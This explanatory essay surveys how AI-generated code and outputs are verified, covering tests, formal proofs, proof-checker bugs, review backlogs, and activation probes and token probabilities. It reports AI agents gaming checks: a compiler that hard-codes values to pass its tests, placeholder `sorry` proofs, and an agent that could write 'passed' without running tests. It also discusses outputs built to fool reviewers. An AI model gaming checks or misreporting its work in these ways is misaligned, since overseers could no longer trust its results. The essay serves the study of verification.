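# Can verification keep pace with AI-generated software and other model outputs?

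## What does it mean to verify something a language model produced?

Verifying an output means establishing that it meets a stated requirement. The output may be a program, a mathematical proof or a sentence about someone's birthday, and the methods range from a quick reading to a machine-checked proof. Engineers verified software long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Language models have made verification more pressing because they produce large amounts of plausible code and text, and the way they work doesn't guarantee that any of it is correct.

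A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Mason and Anand (2026) describe in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, the model encodes the input, passes it through many layers of computation and calculates a probability for each token that could come next, after which one token is picked, often by a weighted random draw. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The random draw helps explain an observation by the security company Trail of Bits in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that the same prompt run twice will probably yield different code.

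A language model gives a continuation high probability when similar text tends to continue that way, whether or not the continuation is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training leads a model to make errors even if its training text contains none. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts got three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for any person, 364 wrong dates read as smoothly as the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they predict that at least a fifth of the birthdays given by a model with only its initial training will be wrong.

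### One function, several checks

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and gets this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The line `best = 0` is a mistake here, but a model is likely to write it because programs that add things up correctly start a running value at zero. Whether anyone notices depends on the checker, which is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the output. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output and *complete* if it never rejects a right one. Either property is trivial to get alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything respectively, and most real checkers give up some of one to keep the other.

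The check that takes the least effort is reading the code. A reviewer in a hurry could easily approve these six lines, since the names are sensible and the loop visits every number.

The next way to verify the function is to test it. Suppose the tests check that it returns 3 for `[3, 1, 2]`, 7 for `[7]` and 4 for `[-2, 4, 1]`. It passes all three, including the one with a negative number. But it returns 0 for `[-3, -1, -2]`, which is not in the list, and no test covers that input. The tests sample only three of an unlimited number of possible inputs, so passing them is at best statistical evidence that the function is correct.

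A test also needs some way to determine that 3, 7 and 4 are the right answers. Engineers call this the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, describes it as the hard part of a test, because for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance. One shortcut is to take the expected answers from the code itself, but this copies any bugs into the tests. If a second model writes tests from what `largest` currently does, it will record 0 as the expected answer for `[-3, -1, -2]`, and the test suite will then fail when someone fixes the bug.

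A program can also pass a fixed set of tests without doing its job. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks. He writes that it hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. De Moura created Lean, a system for writing and checking proofs, so he has a stake in proof as an alternative to testing, though he grants that tests with generated inputs would probably have caught this case.

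Static analysis examines a program without running it. The most familiar kind is a type checker, which could confirm that `largest` returns a whole number for every list of whole numbers. No set of tests can confirm that for every input, but it is such a weak property that the faulty function has it too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks checks in a table that labels compilation, type checking and tests "deterministic" and expert human review the "gold standard". A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong, and neither label measures how often a bad program gets through.

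To go further, the requirement itself has to become precise. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must satisfy, usually in two parts: a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition that ties the output to the input. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use this same task as their running example, and their specification comes to this:

- Precondition: the list is not empty.
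- Postcondition: the returned value is in the list, and no number in the list is greater than it.

The precondition is needed because an empty list has no largest number. The faulty function always satisfies the second half of the postcondition, that no number is greater, because it raises its running value whenever it finds a larger number and never lowers it. It breaks the first half whenever all the numbers are negative. The postcondition needs both halves because, with only the second, there would be a valid proof that the faulty function is correct.

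A specification this simple can serve as the oracle, because a computer can test both halves of the postcondition for any list. An exercise in *Teaching the Formalization of Mathematical Theories and Algorithms* (2018) runs a correct version of the function on every array of up to three numbers between −2 and 2. Of the 875 inputs the tool generated, 155 met the precondition, and the run took 93 milliseconds. The version that starts from zero would fail on 14 of those 155, the ones with only negative numbers. This is much better than three tests picked by hand, but a function that goes wrong only on lists of four or more numbers would still pass.

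Formal verification closes that gap by proving, in machine-checked logic, that the program meets its specification for every input the precondition admits. The repair to `largest` is to start from the first number in the list instead of from zero. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) contains such a version for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. The proof rests on two loop invariants, which are statements that hold each time the loop comes round:

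- No number seen so far is greater than `best`.
- `best` is one of the numbers seen so far.

Both invariants are true at the start, when the function has seen one number and `best` is that number. They stay true after each new number. If the new number is larger than `best`, it becomes `best` and is larger than every earlier number; otherwise, `best` stays the same. When the loop ends, "the numbers seen so far" are the whole list, so the two invariants together give the postcondition. For the faulty version, the argument fails before the loop runs, because zero may not be in the list.

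So the proof covers every list except the empty one, which the precondition excludes. It holds even for lists nobody thought to try, such as an all-negative list or a list of four million numbers. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the proof must also show that the function finishes. It does not show how fast the function runs.

A proof checker rejects a correct program if nobody has supplied a proof it accepts. Li and colleagues compare two correct versions of the largest-number function. In the first, the recursion follows the shape of the specification and the proof is direct. The second is shorter and arguably what an experienced programmer would write, but its proof needs an additional, more general statement about arbitrary starting values, which is not apparent from the specification. A model that has written the shorter version may never find that statement. Proof checking is therefore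 sound, provided the checker has no bugs, but incomplete in practice. A test suite with the right expected answers never rejects a correct program, but it accepts many incorrect ones.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

A model that can write a wrong function can also write a wrong proof, but the wrong proof does less harm because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. The invariants in the Verus program are an example of a certificate, which is extra material delivered with an answer to make it easy to check. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, in which people write proofs for a machine to check, go further by using a complete formal proof as the certificate. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules of the logic. This check requires no insight into why the proof works and doesn't depend on who wrote it.

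In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe an arrangement in which a small, trusted checker verifies the results of an untrusted search. The search can be done by a mathematician, a model or a swarm of models, however complicated or unreliable. Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of code, which a determined person can read. The principle is usually called the De Bruijn criterion, as in the teaching project Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath of 1967 was an early proof checker. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the AI agent Claude Code used this approach to write a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. The researcher in charge told it what to prove next and explained the reasoning in a few places where it got stuck,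 but wrote no proof code. When the agent made mistakes, the proof assistant Rocq rejected them and the agent tried again.

Verification still relies on a trusted base, which consists of the checker, the specification, and the assumptions about the language and machine that will run the program. A proof can be flawless even if the specification isn't what the user meant. The checker can also have bugs, so Kleppmann's (2025) claim in *Prediction* that it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker" was too strong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because its kernel was missing a check. According to the Lean project's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof also got past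 a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug.

The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report on July 28. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), the flaw would have let through a proof of any statement. The next release, in August, fixed several more soundness bugs. In September, Trail of Bits got Lean to display a nonsensical few-line proof as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026), this time through a bug outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up text.

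The July bug could be triggered only by code that bypassed the ordinary front end and passed definitions straight to the kernel, so an honest proof was very unlikely to trigger it. Fooling two separate kernels also took two separate bugs, which is a reason to run more than one and keep both up to date. But Freer and Subramanian warn that even a model with no intention to deceive will find workarounds that make its proof compile, such as leaving in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, which exposes a stray `sorry` but not a bug in the kernel.

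### Where a checker can attach

A *verification hook* is a point in or around a model where an independent checker can obtain evidence about an output, or block it. Programmers use "hook" for any place where outside code can attach to a running system, but "verification hook" is not a standard term and is sometimes used more loosely. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses it for a few lines of code that scan the latest messages of an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools) for signs that it is about to submit its work. If the code finds no trace of a test run, it adds a reminder to run the failing test. The reminder was useful, and with it the score on the tasks used to develop the system rose from 62.5 to 72.5. But the code looks only for certain words, so an agent could satisfy it by writing "passed" without running the test. This is barely a verification hook under the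 stricter definition, because the code doesn't check the work or block its submission.

A hook *inside the model* draws on the computation that produced the text. Most interfaces return the text and discard the probabilities behind it. Mason and Anand tested whether those probabilities help to tell sound answers from fabricated ones, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The spread of probabilities at each token scored 0.757. Asking the models how confident they were scored between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than guessing, because they expressed the most confidence in their fabrications. The token probabilities can help decide which answers to check first, but they can't settle whether any one answer is right. A model that wrote `best = 0` because the line is common in code might have given it a high probability.

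A hook *in the output* is material that a checker can use, such as the two loop invariants or a full formal proof. The model has to produce this material along with the answer. The checker can then work from the text alone, without any information about the model.

A hook *around the model* is part of the software that calls it. An early design, *Language hooks* (2024), streams text out of a model while external programs validate and add to it. The system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) runs checks before and after an agent's actions, and accepts a proof only after certain verification steps succeed. For `largest`, such a hook could run Verus on every version the model submits and keep the function out of the codebase until one passes. Anyone who runs a model can build this kind of hook, but a hook inside the model requires the developer to expose the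 numbers. Mason and Anand see the industry moving towards exposing less.

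## Why is generation said to outrun checking?

Wherever a checker attaches to a model, it has to keep up with the model's output. People give several reasons to think it can't, and these are easy to confuse. Some apply to any checker, while others depend on how fast people can read and so don't apply when a machine does the checking.

### The backlog

Suppose 100 changes to a codebase arrive every working day and reviewers can clear 40. The backlog grows by 60 a day. After 20 working days it holds 1,200 changes, and a new change will wait 30 working days for review. The team can slow the arrivals, hire reviewers, or let automatic checks settle some changes without human review. Without fewer arrivals or more reviewers, automatic checks have to settle at least 60% of the changes to stop the backlog from growing. If arrivals rise to 1,000 a day, the checks have to settle at least 96%.

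Generation can outrun checking even when checking is easier than writing. Say a change takes a person four hours to write and one hour to review. If a model cuts the writing time to nothing, each change still takes an hour to review, so a team that reviews everything can become at most five times as productive. In practice, a backlog of unreviewed changes may never appear, because reviewers under pressure can approve changes they have barely read and let defects through undetected.

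*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on AI and software engineering, says that reviewers who face very large AI-written changes get tired and trust the AI too readily, so they miss subtler faults. AI agents also write flawed tests that run more of the code but confirm the wrong behaviour. These are the judgements of the workshop's experts, not measurements. The experts propose automated checking that can grow with the volume of code.

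In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the British government funding agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it "has not kept pace". She cites a more modest example, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

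*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 he had a pre-release Claude model translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, the work took 11 days, and the final change added just over a million lines. One person working eight hours a day would have had to read about three lines a second to finish reading the added lines in 11 days.

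Sumner, who works for Anthropic, thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Spread over the 11 days, that is roughly three engineer-days of work an hour, which is remarkable but not months of work an hour. The agents produced the raw text much faster, adding about 758,000 lines in nine hours on May 4, but Sumner writes of the first full draft that "absolutely none of it worked yet". Most of the remaining time went on compiler errors, failing tests and clean-up. So checking and repair took only days, but that was still far longer than generation, even though machines did most of both.

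Sumner read some of the agents' output himself and left the line-by-line checking to machines. Two other instances of Claude reviewed every change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to find what was wrong with it. In one case they caught code that gave a library a block of memory to use later and then freed it immediately. Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million assertions per run, then had to pass on every platform.

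At least 19 regressions got through, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig runs the code inside an `assert` in every build, but Rust removes the code inside a `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive. The translated line contained a step the program needed, so the program worked for developers but failed for users. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

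After the merge, the team added round-the-clock fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to provoke failures. By July this had executed Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. This division of labour is workable, and it shows how much the backlog argument depends on people doing the checking. But Bun was an unusually good candidate because, unlike a new program, it had a working original to compare against and a large test suite in a third language, TypeScript, which the translation left unchanged.

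### Rice's theorem

Automatic checkers are also limited by a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others don't, provided the property depends on what a program computes rather than how its text looks. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. Now suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it returns the largest number in any non-empty list. Take any program `P` that may or may not finish, and put it in front of the repaired version of `largest`:

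```python
def combined(numbers):
    P()
    return largest(numbers)
```

`combined` returns the right answer if `P` finishes and never returns if `P` runs forever. The checker's verdict on `combined` would therefore show whether `P` finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every `P`.

The theorem applies to every algorithm, so a faster computer or a better model can't avoid it. But it rules out only a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. A sound checker that sometimes rejects correct programs is still possible.

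*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of the theorem for the tools that programmers use. It distinguishes analysis, in which a tool has to find true statements about a program, from verification, in which the tool checks statements it is given. The paper makes precise the common belief among programmers that analysis is harder.

It helps if a program comes with a proof of correctness, which the recipient can require, rejecting any program without one. Checking a given proof is a finite, mechanical task, so nobody has to decide anything about arbitrary programs. Whoever wrote `combined` would have to prove that `P` finishes. If they couldn't, the checker would reject `combined`, perhaps wrongly, and they could submit `largest` on its own instead.

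This shifts the work to finding the proof, but that difficulty is practical and shrinking, whereas the limit set by Rice's theorem is permanent.

### Choosing from many attempts

Most checks don't require a proof of correctness. Tests, human reviewers and models that grade other models all let some wrong outputs through, which matters most when a model makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes.

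Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *t* the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a share *pt* are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. So the share of accepted outputs that are correct is:

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of attempts are correct, 83% of the outputs it accepts are correct. On a harder task, where 1% of attempts are correct, that figure falls to 17%, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed. The table shows the counts for 10,000 attempts, along with two cases in which a second checker examines whatever the first one accepts.

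| Correct attempts | Checking | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One checker | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |
| 1% | One checker | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1% | A second checker with independent errors | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 1% | A second checker that misses half of what the first missed | 100 | 248 | 29% |

More attempts don't raise the 17%, because they add correct and wrong outputs in the same proportions. They do raise the chance of getting at least one correct output, which is 63% after 100 attempts at the harder task. But about five wrong outputs will also pass, and the checker can't distinguish them from a correct one. An agent that retries until something passes will need about 17 attempts on average, and the output that passes will still be correct only 17% of the time.

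Fixing this requires a better generator or a stricter checker. For accepted outputs to be 95% correct on the harder task, the checker could let through only about one in 1,900 wrong outputs. Adding a second checker would provide much of that strictness if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But two models trained on similar data may well overlook the same errors, in which case the last row of the table is closer to the truth.

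The formula also treats the false acceptance rate as fixed, which is optimistic. An agent that learns why it failed and revises its work will tend to end up with whatever errors the checker can't detect. The C compiler that hard-coded values to satisfy its tests is an example. All of this applies to both human and automated checkers. Automation can even make the problem worse, because it makes it practical to run a weak checker on a very large number of poor attempts.

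### Who pays for checking

A producer may also skip checks that it could afford. Suppose a review costs $100, and without it there is a 2% chance that a defect will reach users and cost them $20,000. The expected harm is $400, so the review is worth doing. But a producer that bears only a tenth of the harm will weigh $40 against $100 and skip it. If an automatic checker could do the same review for $10, the producer would run it. Automation therefore weakens this argument but doesn't remove it, because some checks will still cost more than the producer stands to lose.

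Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this problem. In their model, a firm automates a task when an AI can do it for less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the result if that costs less than its verification budget. More computing power and more recorded knowledge make automation cheaper. The cost of verifying a task, by contrast, depends on people:

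cost to verify = expert's wage × time until a mistake shows up / expert's experience

A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, but a bad venture-capital investment may take years to reveal itself. Even if an expert can review the investment in an afternoon, verifying it is expensive because someone has to bear responsibility for the outcome until it is known. More experienced experts judge faster, but their higher wages may exceed the value of the time they save. Catalini and his co-authors worry about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

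A firm in the model spends more on verification when it faces more liability and when it runs more agents. As liability approaches zero, the spending falls to the lowest feasible level, and the firm keeps the savings while others bear the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of qualified checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and firms are automating the junior jobs that provide this practice. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with the prediction but does not show that there are fewer competent reviewers.

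Much of the pessimism comes from the paper's model, which ties the cost of verification to human time. Cheaper computing is therefore bound to widen the gap. In an extension, AI does the verifying, so that cost also falls as computing gets cheaper. The paper objects that the generator and the checker may share blind spots, as in the last row of the table above, but it assumes the strength of that effect and doesn't measure it. It also makes an exception for mathematical proofs, which people can check without knowing how a machine found them.

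Producers' incentives also differ. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun and has used the Rust version since June, so a serious regression would have hurt Anthropic, which paid for the rewrite.

One firm's checking can benefit others through shared tools and knowledge of what goes wrong, so each firm has a reason to let others pay for it. Catalini and his co-authors want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good and to make firms liable for more of the harm they cause. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini doubts rules confining AI to assisting people would survive competitive pressure, and that he prefers building verification into how people use AI.

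ARIA's recent spending reflects the same view. The agency had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, but dropped the plan because it expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive "by default" (ARIA, 2025). According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for the team went into tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification instead. ARIA didn't expect those tools to be developed soon enough without support.

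### Where checking is easier

For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If you are given only the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers, there is no known practical way to recover the primes with an ordinary computer, but you can check a proposed pair in a split second. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* includes this example and that of a differential equation, where you can check a solution by substituting it into the equation, even if the solver found it by a lucky guess.

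Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate that no better solution exists. Finding the solution might take a powerful computer, while a phone could check the certificate. Showing that a problem has no solution at all is usually harder, because a failed search may only mean that you didn't search hard enough. Showing that software has no bugs is hard for the same reason, so passing tests usually isn't enough.

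NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, then for some problems checking is easier than solving, whatever method anyone invents.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that this difference determines what AI will learn to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to perform it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify, in his sense, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

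- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse, and not only pass or fail them.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A checker supplies the reward, so a fast and accurate one gives the model more to learn from. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one, meets all five conditions.

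Wei also gives cases where checking takes as much work as generating, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for a coding problem.

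As evidence for the law, Wei observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he adds that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. These results therefore show that AI does well on tasks that are easy to verify, but provide much less evidence about how it does on other tasks.

If the law is even roughly right, generation improves fastest where automatic checking already works. That helps checkers, but the fourth condition is hard to meet. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, although it takes engineers years to build. A layperson can see whether photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will fail under heavy traffic, so training a model on laypeople's verdicts would do little to prevent those faults.

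### The dispute over delegating research

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, want to delegate some of their own work to AI, so they have argued over whether checking work is easier than producing it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, so people could speed up alignment research by having AI do it and concentrating on judging the results.

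Some of his evidence comes from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most relevant example is peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet when two committees assess the same paper, they reach the same decision 77% of the time.

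That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were accurate, since both committees can miss the same flaw. Reviewers do detect real differences in quality in those 12 hours, but a conference can tolerate an error rate that would be alarming in aircraft software.

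Leike listed exceptions to his claim that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test the contents without a laboratory, and low-quality products are often widespread, as one would expect from sellers' incentives. He thought that outputs designed to deceive the checker might be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. If a program might be dangerous to run and reviewers can only read it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

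In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike limited the claim to academic research, including alignment research. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures reverse his example, because forging one is very hard without the secret key, while anyone can verify a signature. Whether a signature is easy to check depends on how people designed it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the general principle that checking is easier than generating in 2022. He argued that using P and NP to support it is nearly circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he pointed out that anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

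A reviewer can send back any program whose behaviour isn't clear and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth replied that this looks much less safe when the author may be trying to fool the reviewer, because a deceptive program would seem clear. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

Wentworth's critics answered that delegation doesn't require catching every problem, only a reasonable chance of catching one. They also argued that confirming a flaw can be easier than finding it. A security hole in a program may be very hard to notice, but someone who claims to have found one can prove it by breaking in. A second AI could do the searching, and a person would only have to confirm what it found. Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice the cases that fool them, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence. The critics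 suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, and measuring how long experts take to recognise a flaw after someone has pointed it out.

Both sides have a point, because they are describing different guarantees. AI can find and fix many flaws one at a time, which makes a program better but doesn't guarantee that none remain. If a single hidden flaw could be disastrous, that guarantee is what matters. Replacing the human reviewer with a machine doesn't provide it either, because a determined adversary can look for flaws the machine misses.

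Checkers can avoid the hardest version of the problem by restricting what authors submit or by asking them for more information. Many websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They accept a much simpler markup language and generate the HTML themselves. Prime numbers show how more information can help. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but it is hard to verify from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author also sends the factors, the check is easy.

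## What can a checker take hold of in today's models?

To restrict what a model submits, or get more information out of it, a checker needs something in the model to work with. One view is that current models offer nothing suitable. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025) writes in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* that language models "lack verifiable guarantees" and suggests, echoing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that reliability may depend on architectures that manipulate symbols explicitly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to models optimising for likelihood rather than truth in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*.

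That is a fair description of standard models, but a checker can still do something at each of the five stages the faulty `largest` function passes through on its way from the model to somebody's codebase. The last stage is a tool call, an agent's request to run a command or edit a file.

| Stage | What a checker can read | What it can block | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | The numbers that each layer produces | Outputs that a classifier flags | Whether a pattern from familiar tasks holds on new ones |
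| Token probabilities | How likely each next token is | Outputs with low scores | Whether likely code does its job |
| Sampling | The text so far and the candidates for the next token | Any token that breaks a rule of grammar or typing | Whether a legal program is the right one |
| Finished text | The whole output | Delivery to the user | Anything the stated requirement leaves out |
| Tool call | The command and, later, its result | The command, before it runs | Effects that nobody wrote a check for |

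### Activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. These numbers may differ between right and wrong programs, even though nobody designed them to represent correctness. To find out, researchers have a model write many programs, run tests on them, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations which programs passed. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model already produces the activations.

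Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did this with two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem, then judged in one word whether each was correct. With passing and failing programs weighted equally, these verdicts were right only 57% to 74% of the time. The probability the model assigned to "yes" was more informative than the verdict, and a probe on the activations was better still when tested on the programming language it was trained on. The table shows the results when the language changed. A score of 0.878 means that a random passing program ranks above a random failing one 87.8% of the time.

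| Model | Signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Probability of "yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss | Probability of "yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |

The probe's lead shrinks for one model and disappears for the other. Even the good scores are partly misleading, because they reflect both the ability to recognise problems that the model tends to fail and the ability to distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem. On the second ability alone, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, scored 0.891, about the same as one that read them after the finished solution. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports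 a similar early signal in a smaller Qwen model.

A probe that runs before the code is written can't detect the line `best = 0`. It can help a team decide which problems need more testing, but not which of ten solutions to keep.

Campos and her co-authors also tried to predict when the model's own yes-or-no verdict was right. A probe for this scored 0.699 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, but 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, when they moved it to BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely on software libraries.

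One proposed remedy is to find the part of the activations that determines the verdict. This is done by copying some of the activations from one run into another and checking whether the second run then gives the first run's answer. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used only this part transferred better to a new language, scoring 0.728 against 0.668 for an ordinary probe. For gpt-oss, there was no reliable gain. In some of its layers, copying the activations changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but a probe on the same activations was almost useless for predicting whether the verdict was right.

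Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, studied the harder task of picking the one correct program out of four. They took the average activations of correct programs, subtracted the average for incorrect ones, and scored each new program by how far its activations lay in that direction. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, averaged over four models and several ways of reading the activations, the results depended heavily on where the examples came from:

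- Examples from BigCodeBench itself: 56.7%.
- Examples from another benchmark, MBPP+: 35.2%.
- Examples from tasks that a model had made up: 21.5%.
- Correct BigCodeBench solutions, paired with copies containing one deliberate bug: 19.6%.

The deliberate bug was the only difference within each pair. The resulting direction separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy, but it was no use for judging programs that a model had written from scratch. On the simpler HumanEval benchmark, the choice of examples mattered much less. Ribeiro and his co-authors recommend tuning the method for each model and benchmark, which is hard to do for a new task.

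Activations might also be used to improve the output instead of judging it. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tried this on six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Their probes distinguished passing from failing code, though no more consistently than the models' confidence did. Pushing the activations in the "correct" direction didn't reliably improve the code, while pushing them the other way made it worse.

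### Token probabilities

The model turns its final activations into a probability for each possible next token. A low probability is a weak warning sign for code. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 measures of uncertainty in generated code, plus six that use only the prompt, on four open models. The best of the 17 varied by model and benchmark, and its score ranged from 0.598 to 0.696. Mason and Anand's score for fabricated answers was higher, at 0.757.

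Token probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness because the model gives one to each token, while correctness depends on what the whole program does. In one of Rathnasuriya and Yang's examples, the task was to compare every pair of elements in a list. One program did so and another compared only neighbours, but their average token probabilities were about the same. Correct code can also have low token probabilities. For example, a model might split its probability among the names `best`, `biggest` and `maximum`, leaving each with a low probability even though any of them would work.

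Recalibration can make such scores match actual success rates more closely without making them more useful. If a model solves 70% of the tasks in a benchmark, a score of 70% for every program it writes is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a checker choose which programs to check. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that recalibrated scores predicted little beyond this overall pass rate. Asking the models to abstain when unsure didn't reliably prevent wrong answers either.

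Comparing several attempts doesn't solve the problem either. Campos and colleagues measured how similar a model's activations were across attempts at the same task, expecting them to be similar when the model can solve it. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, this measure scored 0.504, about the same as guessing.

These experiments on probes and probabilities mostly used small models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters in the studies by Campos, Ribeiro, Rathnasuriya and their co-authors. The strongest models may give better signals, but outsiders can't test this unless developers give them access to the activations.

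### Constrained decoding

At the sampling stage a checker can do more than raise a warning. *Constrained decoding* stops a model from choosing any token that would break a formal rule. The software sets the probability of each illegal token to zero, then divides the others by their total so that they add up to 1 again:

new probability = old probability / total probability of all legal tokens

Suppose a model has written `for n in numbers` in Python, and its next token could be an opening brace, a colon, or a square bracket. The brace, which some other languages use here, would be a syntax error. The colon would finish the line, and the bracket could begin `numbers[1:]`, which skips the first number.

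| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | 0.5 | 0 |
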